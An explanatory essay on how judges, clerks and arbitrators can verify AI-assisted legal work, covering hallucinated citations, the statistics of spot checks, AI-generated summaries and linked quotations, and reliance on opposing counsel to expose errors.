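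The brief had gone through three rounds of AI review. Feldman testified that he ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself. He suspected that the tools had introduced the errors, but Failla found this account incoherent. She concluded that AI had generated the false cases and that Feldman had failed to verify them. She did not establish what each tool had checked, so the case can't be used to calculate a miss rate for any of them. But it shows that a lawyer can truthfully say a brief went through three reviews even when nearly a quarter of its cases are invented.

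### The chance of missing every bad citation

Suppose a clerk had picked five of Feldman's 60 cases at random and looked them up. There are 5,461,512 ways to choose five cases from 60, and 1,370,754 of them contain only the 46 genuine cases. Dividing the second number by the first gives a 25% chance that the clerk finds nothing wrong. For a brief with N citations, m of them bad, and k checked, the formula is

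P(all bad citations missed) = C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Multiplying 46/60 × 45/59 × 44/58 × 43/57 × 42/56 gives the same answer. Each fraction is the chance that the next pick is genuine if all the earlier ones were.

The table shows how often a random check of a brief with 60 citations misses every bad one, assuming the clerk recognizes any bad citation they open.

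| Citations checked | 14 bad | 2 bad | 1 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 84% | 92% |
| 10 | 5% | 69% | 83% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 44% | 67% |
| 30 | under 0.01% | 25% | 50% |

Ten checks would very probably have exposed Feldman's brief. But if only one of the 60 citations is false, the clerk must open 57 to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Spot checks are therefore likely to expose careless drafting but likely to miss a single false claim, even one that decides the case.

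Ten clean random checks don't quite rule out a brief as bad as Feldman's by the usual 5% standard, because a brief with 14 invented cases would still pass them 5.4% of the time. An eleventh clean check would lower that chance to 3.9%.

When a clerk compares two briefs, chance can also make one side look more careless than the other. Suppose both sides file briefs as bad as Feldman's and the clerk checks five citations in each. The clerk will catch both sides 56% of the time, neither 6% of the time, and only one 38% of the time. When only one side is caught, the clerk may wrongly conclude that the other side's lawyer was more careful. A clerk who finds a false citation in one brief should check more of the other before comparing the lawyers.

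### When the clerk opens a bad citation and does not notice

The table assumes a clerk who never errs. Let s be the probability that a clerk who opens a bad citation recognizes it as bad. A randomly chosen citation is bad with probability m/N, so each check exposes an error with probability s·m/N, and the chance that k checks expose nothing is roughly

(1 − s·m/N)^k

This is an approximation because it assumes the clerk might pick the same citation twice. With s = 1, it gives a 26% chance of finding nothing in five checks of Feldman's brief, close to the exact 25%. If the clerk recognizes only half of the bad citations (s = 0.5), the chance of finding nothing rises to 54% with five checks and is still 29% with ten.

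No study seems to have measured s for law clerks. It should be high for invented cases, which a database search normally exposes, and lower for unsupported citations. Verma and Liu and colleagues found that software also does worse on the subtler errors.

Careful reading does not replace a lookup. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. The data come from GPTZero, a company that makes AI detection tools, and they don't show how many invented references reviewers caught in papers they rejected. The affected papers had about two invented references each. If a paper had 60 references and two were invented, a reviewer who looked up five at random would miss both 84% of the time.

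*HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of language technology conferences, found that matching titles against reference databases was enough to detect invented references. Reviewers working outside their own field found it nearly impossible to spot them by eye. Most judges and clerks are generalists, so they are often in the same position.

### Random checks and checks of the decisive citations

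A clerk can open the citations the outcome depends on instead of choosing at random. In the freezer dispute, these include *Alder*, *Brandt* and pages 112 and 114 of the record. If they were among 60 citations, a random sample of four would have only a 7% chance of including any particular one of them.

The weakness of this method is that a lawyer can predict it. A lawyer who is short of time and knows that a judge's clerks open the leading case under each heading can read those cases and leave the other citations as the AI system wrote them. A dishonest lawyer can put a false claim where nobody is likely to look, such as in a sentence that reads like settled background law. The bakery's lawyer cites the overruled *Pell* in a sentence like this, although *Pell*'s rule on when the time for notice begins could decide the case.

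If a clerk checks k of a brief's N citations at random, each citation has a k/N chance of selection wherever the lawyer puts it, as long as the clerk draws the sample after the brief arrives and uses a random number generator. A clerk who tries to pick randomly by eye is likely to favor citations that look important or odd.

A false citation can matter even if the outcome doesn't depend on it, because it is evidence of how the lawyer prepared the rest of the brief. The clerk also has to use the briefs themselves to decide which citations matter, before knowing which of their statements are true.

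The clerk can combine the two methods by opening every citation that seems decisive and then a random sample of the rest. Suppose six of the 60 citations are decisive and the clerk has time for ten checks, which leaves four for the other 54. If the lawyer had verified the six but left 14 invented cases among the rest, the four random checks would catch at least one 71% of the time. Ten random checks across the whole brief would do so 95% of the time, but would include any given decisive citation only 17% of the time. The lower chance of detecting general carelessness seems worth accepting when a false statement in a decisive citation could change the ruling. If any of the ten checks fails, the clerk has good reason to open the other 50.

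Suspicion can also guide the choice of what to check. After Failla ordered Feldman to explain his brief, he sent a florid response about the scribes of ancient Assyria, then three days later a letter that opened with a nine-line run-on sentence. The contrast made her examine both documents more closely, and she found that a quotation he had attributed to a real decision came from an online article about it. MacMull then noticed that Feldman's proposed reply brief cited a case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, that did not exist as cited. Feldman and others had cited the intended decision correctly in earlier filings.

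A random sample could easily have missed either error. Failla entered default judgment against Feldman's client, and in October 2026 she awarded MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), she reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report their opponents' faulty citations.

### How many passed checks are enough?

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) mathematically models a person who must decide whether to accept an AI system's claim. It adapts interactive proofs, a method from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The verifier in this model is a person with limited time who sometimes makes mistakes, whereas the standard theory assumes a verifier that never does.

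Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI system claims has no conflicts. The organizer first lists every requirement the schedule must meet. In each round, the organizer draws one requirement at random, asks the AI system for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If a speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the schedule fails the requirement that these sessions don't overlap, and the organizer rejects it.

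Each passed check strengthens the evidence for the claim. The organizer starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each pass, where q̄ is the highest chance that a false claim would pass that check. The organizer accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk the organizer is willing to take of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, the value must reach 20. If time runs out first, the organizer rejects the claim.

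To calculate q̄, the organizer needs two bounds. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. When a schedule has J requirements and at least one is violated, a random draw finds a violation with probability at least 1/J, so q = 1 − 1/J. The second, c, is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. Together they give

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

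If both bounds are right, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the AI system answers.

With 100 requirements, 90% reliability and a 5% risk, the organizer needs 332 passed checks. This is more than the number of requirements because the organizer may draw the same one twice. Someone who never erred and crossed off each requirement after checking it would need 95 checks.

The model also lets the organizer mix random checks with follow-up questions about anything suspicious. If only one check in five is random, the number needed rises to 1,663. Zhang and colleagues don't count any errors the follow-up questions might catch, because nobody can guarantee how often they would expose a false claim. In practice, such questions may find the most errors, as they did for Failla, but a clerk cannot calculate how many they would have missed.

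Each extra check also adds a risk of rejecting a true claim, because the AI system may give an inadequate answer or the person may misread a good one. If a is the lowest probability of an adequate answer and c is the person's reliability, a true claim has at least an a × c chance of being accepted after one check, and this guaranteed chance shrinks with every further check. Even if every answer is adequate, a person who is 90% reliable has only a 35% guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim after ten checks.

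Zhang and colleagues work through a case that calls for exactly five checks. An AI system has multiplied two large tables of numbers, and a quick random check catches a wrong product at least half the time. They allow a 5% risk of accepting a wrong product and a 10% risk of rejecting a right one. Four checks would accept wrong products too often, and six would reject right ones too often. Redoing the whole multiplication once would miss the 5% target, because they assume the person doing it makes a mistake 6.2% of the time. With an easier multiplication, and so fewer mistakes, redoing it once would meet both targets.

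The model's rule of rejecting a brief at the first failure is too strict for chambers, because a clerk would not reject a brief over one wrong volume number. The clerk would look again, which takes time away from other citations. The same trade-off remains, because checking more citations makes it more likely that an honest lawyer will have to answer for a clerk's mistake.

Nobody has tested the model on people. The paper's simulations used a second AI as the verifier. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of 47 wrong first answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 101 of 151 right ones without change. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and only 25% of the right ones. The verifier did not follow the model's prescribed checks or threshold, so these figures do not test the model's guarantees. They do suggest that a reviewer's approval is weak evidence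 that an answer is right when the reviewer can't judge the material.

The model covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and Zhang and colleagues expressly exclude contested judgments. It therefore applies to the claim "Every case in this brief exists," because the clerk can list the cases and look each one up, but not to whether the manager "discovered" the defect on March 3. A list drawn from the brief also cannot include what the lawyer left out, such as the service log on page 1,870.

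### Judging an argument one step at a time

Even when a clerk can check every step of an argument, combining the results may not produce a reliable verdict. William Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a research organisation, tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). In their method, which they called factored evaluation, each judge saw only one step of an argument, and the researchers combined the answers.

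The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step. Judges who had not read the review estimated how likely one claim was to be true, given the evidence shown for it. Under this method, the main claim passed only if every step seemed valid.

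The researchers analyzed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with at least four judges for each step. At the most favorable setting, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but rejected the other 14 true claims. At another plausible setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, and the method classified 59% of all the claims correctly, not much better than guessing.

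This instability arose mainly because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, giving most of the false claims an average probability above 50%.

The researchers then examined nine false claims that had passed. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One argument was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims showed that the film was political and that he was excited to see it spread, but not that its politics excited him. He was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

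The experiment used short film reviews and judges who were not lawyers, and Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the supporting arguments. A clerk with two briefs, by contrast, can read the whole argument, open the source around a quotation, and consider an opponent's objection in ordinary sentences. The experiment most closely resembles chambers where several interns each check a few citations and report back. In the freezer case, one intern could confirm that the manager thought "something was off" on March 3, and another that *Alder* enforces notice deadlines strictly. Both reports would be correct, but neither intern would have asked whether noticing that something was off counts as discovering a defect.

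## Summaries, highlights and linked quotations in place of the full record

Interns who check citations open the sources, but a judge with less time relies on a bench memo or some other shortened version of the record, which AI systems can now produce too. How much a reader can verify depends on the form of the shortened version. A free-standing summary replaces the document, while highlighting marks passages within it. A recommendation with linked quotations gives an answer alongside passages from the record, each linked to its place in the original.

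The table applies these aids to the manager's testimony in the freezer dispute.

| Aid | What the clerk sees | What the clerk can verify without opening the record | What the clerk may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "The manager noticed a compressor problem on March 3." | Only whether it agrees with the briefs | The technician's reassurance two days later |
| Highlighting | The transcript, with "something was off" shaded | The shaded words and their context, since the transcript is already on screen | Unshaded passages and other documents |
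| Linked quotation | "The bakery discovered the defect on March 3," beside "something was off" and a link to page 112 | Whether those words support the claim | The surrounding testimony, and evidence elsewhere that contradicts it |

The summary in this example is accurate but misleads by omission, which the clerk can't detect from its wording. Highlighting can't introduce false statements because it adds none of its own, though the highlighted passages may be badly chosen. The linked quotation lets the clerk notice that "something was off" may not amount to discovering a defect. The clerk can rely on the quotation only if software has confirmed that the words are on page 112. Otherwise the clerk has to check the page too.

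### Highlighting compared with one-sentence summaries

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, compared summaries with highlighting in an online experiment with 206 students from nine American law schools. All the students read the same three complaints, and the researchers randomly assigned each student to see a summary, highlighting, both or neither. With the text still on screen, the students answered multiple-choice questions about the complaints, such as in which state a debt collector had its address for service. They also rated whether the plaintiff should win and explained their rating.

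Each summary was a single sentence. In one, the student read that the defendants had broken a company's operating agreement by taking out a mortgage and admitting new members without consent. A commercial tool from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters wrote the summaries and produced the highlighting as a by-product. Words that had influenced the summary more were shaded a darker blue, but nobody had trained the model to shade the passages a reader would need.

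Students without AI took just over 22 minutes on average, while students with highlighting alone took just under 16, or 30% less. Students with only the summary saved no time. Students with both aids saved some time, though there was weak evidence that they saved less than students with highlighting alone. Average accuracy on the questions ranged only from 85.4% to 87.7% across the four groups. The aids also made no detectable difference to the students' views of who should win, the length of their explanations, or whether they scrolled to the end of the complaint.

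The experiment measured no loss of quality, but highlighting could have lowered accuracy by a few percentage points without being detected. The researchers treated two groups as equivalent if their averages differed by less than half a standard deviation, which here is nearly seven percentage points.

It is unclear why the highlighting helped. Students with highlighting did no better on the questions whose answers it covered, and their wrong answers followed the same pattern as everyone else's, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the highlighting contained the answers. In a parallel analysis of the same students' scrolling, Nielsen and colleagues found that highlighting did not change the share of time they spent on each part of a document. It also did not seem to make them overconfident, though the researchers asked only about a third of the students about this.

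Their tentative explanation is that the students could recognize the right passage and kept looking until they found it, so highlighting shortened the search without changing its result. If that is right, readers who have to stop before they finish should be more accurate with highlighting than without it. The main experiment had no time limit, so it did not test this prediction, which is the one that matters most in a busy court.

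It is easier to see why the summaries failed. A one-sentence summary about a mortgage does not contain an address for service, so the students had to read the complaint anyway. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that a summary might be more useful for a different task, such as looking for precedents that match a set of facts. The experiment also provides little evidence about much longer summaries, such as a ten-page bench memo.

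An earlier test of the same tool is closer to a clerk's work, because readers had to check AI summaries against the original complaints. Nielsen and colleagues report that Norkute and others timed two legally trained employees doing this in 2021. Shading by influence cut the average time per complaint from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary saved no significant time. In interviews, the employees said the shading had increased their trust in the summaries. The test didn't score quality, so it doesn't show whether that trust was justified.

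The larger experiment also left out bad summaries. The researchers started with 100 complaints and chose three from the 58 whose summaries two lawyers had both rated as ready to publish. Each complaint gave only one side's account, and no student had to weigh it against the defendant's answer. The researchers note that students and judges have behaved differently in experiments that asked them to decide cases, though they think finding facts in a text leaves less room for such differences.

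### Four minutes for 55 pages

The best evidence on linked quotations comes from uncontested cases. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff without a trial. The court must still check that the plaintiff's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied this check at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. It looked at lawsuits by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them.

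The court's staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt collection cases each year. The researchers estimate that a research attorney spends about four minutes on each, based on the number of requests and the staff hours available. In that time the attorney has to verify more than a dozen statutory requirements in about 55 pages of files, some of them scanned images. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so there is rarely an opponent to point out a defect.

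To find out how many defects get through, the researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. Law students working as research assistants applied detailed guidelines that the team had written with the court's judges and attorneys. Three assistants reviewed each case independently, and the majority decided. They found defects of three grades:

- 4% of the cases had a major defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a lawsuit filed after the legal deadline.
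- 10% had inconsistencies in the amounts claimed that should have reduced the judgment.
- 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected in an amended complaint first.

The researchers selected 92 of these cases at the request stage, before knowing the outcome. The court rejected none of them on the requirements the researchers reviewed, although six had a defect of the most serious grade. The researchers estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand such erroneous judgments each year.

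That estimate is rough, because 4% of 188 is only seven or eight cases. The assistants also averaged 14.1 minutes per case, much more time than the court's attorneys had. Two assistants gave the same answer only 88% of the time on whether the plaintiff had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. Even so, the audit is a rare measurement of how many errors remain when court staff do the checking under ordinary conditions.

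### A tool that quotes first and writes second

Worledge and colleagues built a tool, the Default Assistant, to help with this review. It collects its quotations before it writes anything, whereas many AI systems write an answer and its citations together, or write the answer first and look for sources afterwards.

For example, one requirement is that the complaint state when the defendant last made a payment. The software, which has already converted the files to text and divided them by page, retrieves the four or ten pages most relevant to the requirement, depending on the question. A language model, GPT-4.1, then copies out the sentences and tables it identifies as necessary for an answer. Ordinary matching software looks for each of these in the original files, allowing for small differences. If it finds the passage, it replaces the model's copy with the text from the file. Otherwise,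 it discards the copy. After this check, the model receives the remaining quotations and writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

In one example, the recommendation is "Satisfied", and the explanation gives December 4, 2022 as the date of the last payment. The sentence from the complaint that contains this date appears below the explanation. A link opens page 2 of the complaint with the sentence highlighted.

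This order of work prevents the model from presenting an invented sentence as a quotation, and some experiments with AI debates use a similar check. The recommendation may still not follow from the quotation. For example, if a file lists several payments, the model may accurately quote the wrong one.

A recommendation of "Not Satisfied" is harder to verify because it often means that the tool found no evidence. In that case the reader has to search the files to confirm it, since no quotation can prove that a statement is missing from 55 pages.

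Unlike all the citation checks, the tool searches the files themselves, so it does not depend on what a lawyer chose to cite. In the freezer dispute, a search for evidence of when the manager learned of the defect might retrieve the service log on page 1,870. But picking the right ten pages out of 2,400 is much harder than picking them out of 55. Worledge and colleagues say that retrieval failures were rare on the cases they used to develop the tool, but they did not try it on a record as large as the one in the freezer dispute.

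### The trial with 66 law students

The researchers tested the tool on 66 law students, randomly assigned to work with or without it. The students all first took an 80-minute training session that the researchers had designed with one of the court's research attorneys. They then had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met each of seven requirements. Each group produced 204 case evaluations, which the researchers compared with the majority labels from the audit.

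Students with the Default Assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, at about 94% compared with about 88%. They were also 25.9% faster, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement, or about a minute and a half per case. The table gives the results for each requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone correct | Tool alone correct | Students with tool correct | Time saved |
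|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment proved, and lawsuit filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
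| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

Only the accuracy gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. These requirements make the reader search many pages for a particular date, amount or address. Worledge and colleagues conclude that such a tool may help most when a person can verify an answer faster than they could find it.

The tool helped less on tasks that required little searching or more reasoning. To compare the amount requested with the amount in the complaint, students only had to look in two known places, and the tool barely changed their overall accuracy. Students with the tool caught 17 of the 18 mismatches, against 11 without it, but they also wrongly rejected slightly more of the valid requests. Tracing who had owned the debt took several steps of reasoning. Six evaluations involved a broken chain of ownership, and students caught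 three of them with the tool and three without.

The trial included few cases with serious defects, which limits what it can show about them. Across all the requirements whose failure should prevent a judgment, students caught nine of eleven defective cases with the tool and eight without it. No case lacked a valid declaration or evidence of the debtor's agreement, so the high scores in those two rows show only that students seldom rejected good papers. Much of the overall gain came from students wrongly rejecting fewer cases. For example, when students rejected a case over the date of the last payment, they were right 57% of the time with the tool and 41% without it.

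The tool's error rate ranged from about 2% on the sworn declaration to 13% on the date of the last payment. Students caught most of its mistakes, but in a few cases across the requirements they followed a wrong recommendation where students without the tool had answered correctly. The linked quotations therefore did not eliminate over-reliance. The researchers found that the gains from accepting correct recommendations were larger than these losses.

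The trial does not show how much the quotations contributed. On average, students with the tool were only about one percentage point more accurate than the tool alone, so they could have gained most of their accuracy by agreeing with it. The trial had no third group that saw the recommendations without the quotations, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

Conditions at the court also differ from those in the trial. The students had ten minutes per case and a checklist, and even without the tool they rejected more defective cases than the court had. The court's attorneys have four minutes per case but far more experience. The tool might help them more, because they have less time to search, or less, because they already know where to look. Over months of use, they might also trust it too much or too little. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

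The results are even harder to apply to a contested motion. In a default case, only one party has filed anything, and trained assistants can usually agree on the answer for each requirement. In the freezer dispute, the tool would find "something was off" on page 112 and the technician's advice about a reset on page 114. Both quotations would pass the matching step. If the tool recommended "discovered on March 3" and showed only page 112, the clerk would see an accurate quotation with a working link. To verify the recommendation, the clerk would have to decide the legal question, which takes as long with the tool as without it. A designer could require quotations for both answers before the tool recommends either, but nobody seems to have tested that with legal readers.

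### Summaries already in use

Courts and agencies are already using AI summaries without waiting for better evidence on them. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a dispute with the British tax authority, Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize the documents. He was deciding a procedural application on written submissions, without hearing witnesses. He said that he had treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate, that he had not used AI for legal research, and that the decision was his own.

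The parties learn from the disclosure that the judge checked the summaries. It gives no error rate or figure for time saved, and a single ruling could hardly provide either. A party who believes a judge overlooked an argument would also need to see the summary to know whether it left the argument out.

The British asylum system is the best source of published figures on errors. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews for the ministry's decision-makers. EIN, an immigration law news service, reports that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case in a pilot between May and December 2024.

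Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete and removed those from the pilot, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a page of parliamentary questions. Of the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% said they were not fully confident in the information. At the time of the answer, the ministry had not put the tool into regular use.

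Decision-makers saved 23 minutes with summaries that specialists had already screened. Without the screening, roughly one summary in eleven (9%) would have reached them with a fault that the specialists considered serious enough to remove the summary. If decision-makers had to compare each summary with its transcript themselves, they would lose some or all of the time saved. The 9% is a share of summaries rather than individual statements, and it depends on how strict the specialists were.

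A faulty summary of one of two opposing briefs can bias the comparison between them. If each summary had an independent 9% chance of a fault, exactly one would be faulty in about 16% of disputes, and both would be faulty in under 1%. Legal briefs differ from asylum interviews, so the true rate could be much higher or lower, but unless faults are very common, most disputes with a faulty summary will have only one.

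Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a campaign group's policy paper, objects that summarizing interviews with people whose first language isn't English adds risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. A legal opinion that EIN describes objects more generally that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" when they could simply index or organize the source material. Highlighting would avoid this objection, since every word on the screen would still be the applicant's or the interviewer's.

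### Summaries that the parties review

In the Home Office pilot, specialists had to find the faults. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a service that has the parties do part of this work, since they know their own arguments best. The association administers arbitration, in which the parties privately agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. The service began with construction disputes and has since added commercial ones. Both sides must agree to use it, and it takes only two-party cases that an arbitrator can decide from documents. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that this excludes cases that depend on a witness's credibility.

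According to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's current description of the service, each party first submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI system summarizes each party's submission, and that party confirms or corrects the summary. The system then produces summaries of the whole case, including the parties' positions, the key issues and a timeline, and the parties can comment on these too. Next it analyzes the key issues for a human arbitrator to review and drafts an award, the arbitrator's equivalent of a judgment. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing it. The parties never see the analysis or the draft.

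The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) call the AI system's draft a "preliminary decision". The final award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, except in unusual circumstances. The rules limit the AI system and the arbitrator to the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions.

The American Arbitration Association gives two reasons for the review step. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* says that the parties' comments give the arbitrator a clearer record. *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* adds that people accept a decision more readily when they feel heard and understood. The second reason may well be true, but a losing party's acceptance isn't evidence that the decision was right.

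According to the association's own figures, the service resolves cases 20% to 25% faster and cuts costs by 35% to 45%. We found no independent evaluation of the service and no published count of how many summaries the parties correct or how many drafts the arbitrators change. Travers Smith, another law firm, says the system's reliability in practice remains to be seen, and that parties would want to know whether the human arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI decision in each case.

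### What a party can confirm about a summary

Suppose that Coldline and the bakery agree to use this service and submit the manager's testimony as a transcript. The AI system summarizes the bakery's case but leaves out the fallback argument that a seller's knowledge excuses late notice. An arbitrator who reads only the summary can't tell that anything is missing, but the bakery's lawyer can, because he made the argument, and he has every reason to complain. Asking the parties to confirm the summary is therefore a good way to catch omissions from their own submissions, provided that their lawyers read it carefully. A lawyer who let AI draft his brief without checking it may confirm the summary without checking it either.

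An error in a party's favor is less likely to be caught. Suppose the summary of Coldline's case states that the manager "knew the compressor was failing" on March 3. This overstates his testimony, which was that something was off. Coldline's lawyer benefits from the mistake, and the bakery's lawyer would object only if he saw it. The later round of summaries, which covers both parties' positions, may therefore matter more than each side's review of its own summary.

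Confirming a summary also does not show that the submission is true. The bakery's lawyer cites *Fenn v. Talbot*, which does not exist, and an accurate summary of his brief will include it. He can truthfully confirm that the summary states his argument correctly. The arbitrator then receives the invented case in a summary that a party has approved, and someone still has to check whether the case exists.

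The service log raises a different problem because neither lawyer relied on it. If neither party submits it, the rules prevent the arbitrator from considering it. If it is somewhere in a long exhibit, each lawyer can truthfully confirm a summary of their arguments that leaves it out. The arbitrator will then see it only if the AI system picks it out of the exhibit or the arbitrator reads that far.

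Finally, the comparison between the two summaries can be wrong even when both are accurate. The AI system might conclude that the manager discovered the defect on March 3 and give no weight to the technician's reassurance, even though the summary of the bakery's case describes that reassurance correctly. The mistake would first appear in the analysis of the key issues, which the parties don't see, so the bakery's lawyer could not point it out before the award. After the award, the rules allow the arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

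## Whether the opposing side exposes errors and omissions

The bakery's lawyer sees his opponent's brief and can correct its errors, which he can't do for an analysis he never sees. American courts rely on him to attack the brief, and if he does this well, the clerk has far less to check.

### The case for relying on the opponent

Coldline's lawyer claims that the manager discovered the defect on March 3. The clerk has never met the manager and may have only an hour to spend on the question. The bakery's lawyer has interviewed the manager, heard him testify and spent months with the documents, so the lawyer knows about the technician's reassurance on page 114. The lawyer also has a strong reason to bring it up, because the bakery may lose if the judge accepts March 3.

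Finding page 114 in a 2,400-page record could take a clerk days, but once the opposing lawyer has cited it, the judge can read it in a minute. If Coldline's brief makes 40 factual claims and the bakery contests three, the judge can spend most of the available time on those three. Experiments in which two AI systems argue before a human judge rely on the same reasoning, that a judge can check a problem more easily once an opponent has pointed it out.

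The argument is strongest for omissions, which a clerk can find only by redoing the research. Clerks rarely have time for that, but the opposing lawyer has to research the same dispute anyway to write his own brief. He argues for the opposite conclusion, so he should find authorities and testimony that the first lawyer had no reason to look for. This is how the clerk in the freezer case learned of *Brandt*.

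Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's model ethics rules provides some further protection. It requires lawyers to disclose controlling authority that they know to be directly against their client, if the other side hasn't cited it. This requirement covers law but not unhelpful facts. It also applies only to authority the lawyer knows about, so a lawyer who relied on an AI draft and never came across an adverse decision wouldn't have to disclose it.

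Opponents do catch errors. *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) was a dispute over medication coverage under the military's health program. The plaintiff, who was representing himself according to Bloomberg Law, told the court that a government lawyer's brief contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented what courts had held. The court checked and found that he was right. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, opposing lawyers also discovered the false citations in *Flycatcher* and in another New York case, *LeTennier*. The defendants in *Leiske* caught errors that were harder to find, because the false statements in the corrected brief cited real cases.

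### Numbered statements of fact

Some courts require the parties to identify their factual disagreements in a form that a clerk can check line by line. A well-known example is Local Civil Rule 56.1 of the Southern and Eastern Districts of New York, the federal trial courts for New York City and nearby counties. A party moving for summary judgment must file a short, numbered list of the material facts it considers undisputed, citing evidence for each. The other side answers number by number, cites evidence for its denials, and may add facts of its own. If it doesn't specifically dispute a fact, the court treats that fact as admitted for purposes of the motion.

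If the court in the freezer case had this rule, part of the exchange might look like this.

| Coldline's statement | The bakery's response | What the clerk still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The contract gave the bakery 30 days from discovering a defect to report it in writing. (Record 14) | Admitted | Confirm that page 14 contains the clause |
| 2. The manager discovered the defect on March 3. (Record 112) | Disputed. He noticed only that "something was off", and on March 5 the technician told him the unit only needed a reset. (Record 114) | Read both pages and assess whether they leave a genuine dispute |
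| 3. The bakery's written notice reached Coldline on April 20. (Record 260) | Admitted | Confirm the date |
| 4. Coldline did not know of any compressor defect before April 20. (Record 1,530) | None | Check whether page 1,530 supports the statement |

The argument over the date of discovery now depends on two pages of testimony. Statement 4 is more dangerous for the bakery. Its lawyer argues in his brief that Coldline knew about the compressor, but he didn't notice that his AI-drafted response skipped the statement. Page 1,530 is a declaration by Coldline's sales director, who writes only that he personally had heard no complaints, which doesn't establish what the company's technician knew.

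The clerk must open page 1,530 anyway because of two Second Circuit decisions. In *Holtz v. Rockefeller & Co.* (2001), the court held that a numbered statement can't take the place of evidence. A judge may disregard a statement that the cited material doesn't support, even if the other side never answered it. In *Vermont Teddy Bear v. 1-800 Beargram* (2004), a trademark suit, the defendant had not opposed summary judgment. The court still set the judgment aside, holding that a trial judge may not rely solely on the unanswered statements and must be satisfied that the cited evidence supports them.

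The side asking for summary judgment has to show that no trial is needed, and an opponent's silence doesn't show that. The opponent may have left a statement unanswered because it is true, or because nobody read it.

The clerk can check an unanswered statement fairly quickly because the citation gives the page. But the procedure covers only facts that one side chose to list, so the clerk still doesn't see the service log on page 1,870. AI drafting could also make the lists much longer. If a lawyer generates 300 numbered statements in an afternoon, the other side must answer all 300 or risk admitting some. A lawyer who lets AI write the answers may admit facts by accident.

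### Cases in which the opponent missed the errors

One well-documented failure occurred in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over unpaid wages and commissions, and the trial court ruled against her without a trial. Her lawyer's opening brief on appeal contained 23 quotations from cases, 21 of them fabricated. One fabricated quotation, attributed to *Schimmel v. Levin*, explained why the law forbids repeated motions for summary judgment. *Schimmel* is a real decision, but it never mentions summary judgment.

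The owners' lawyer answered Noland's arguments on the merits and didn't alert the court to any of this. He apparently learned of the problem only when the court ordered Noland's lawyer to explain the citations.

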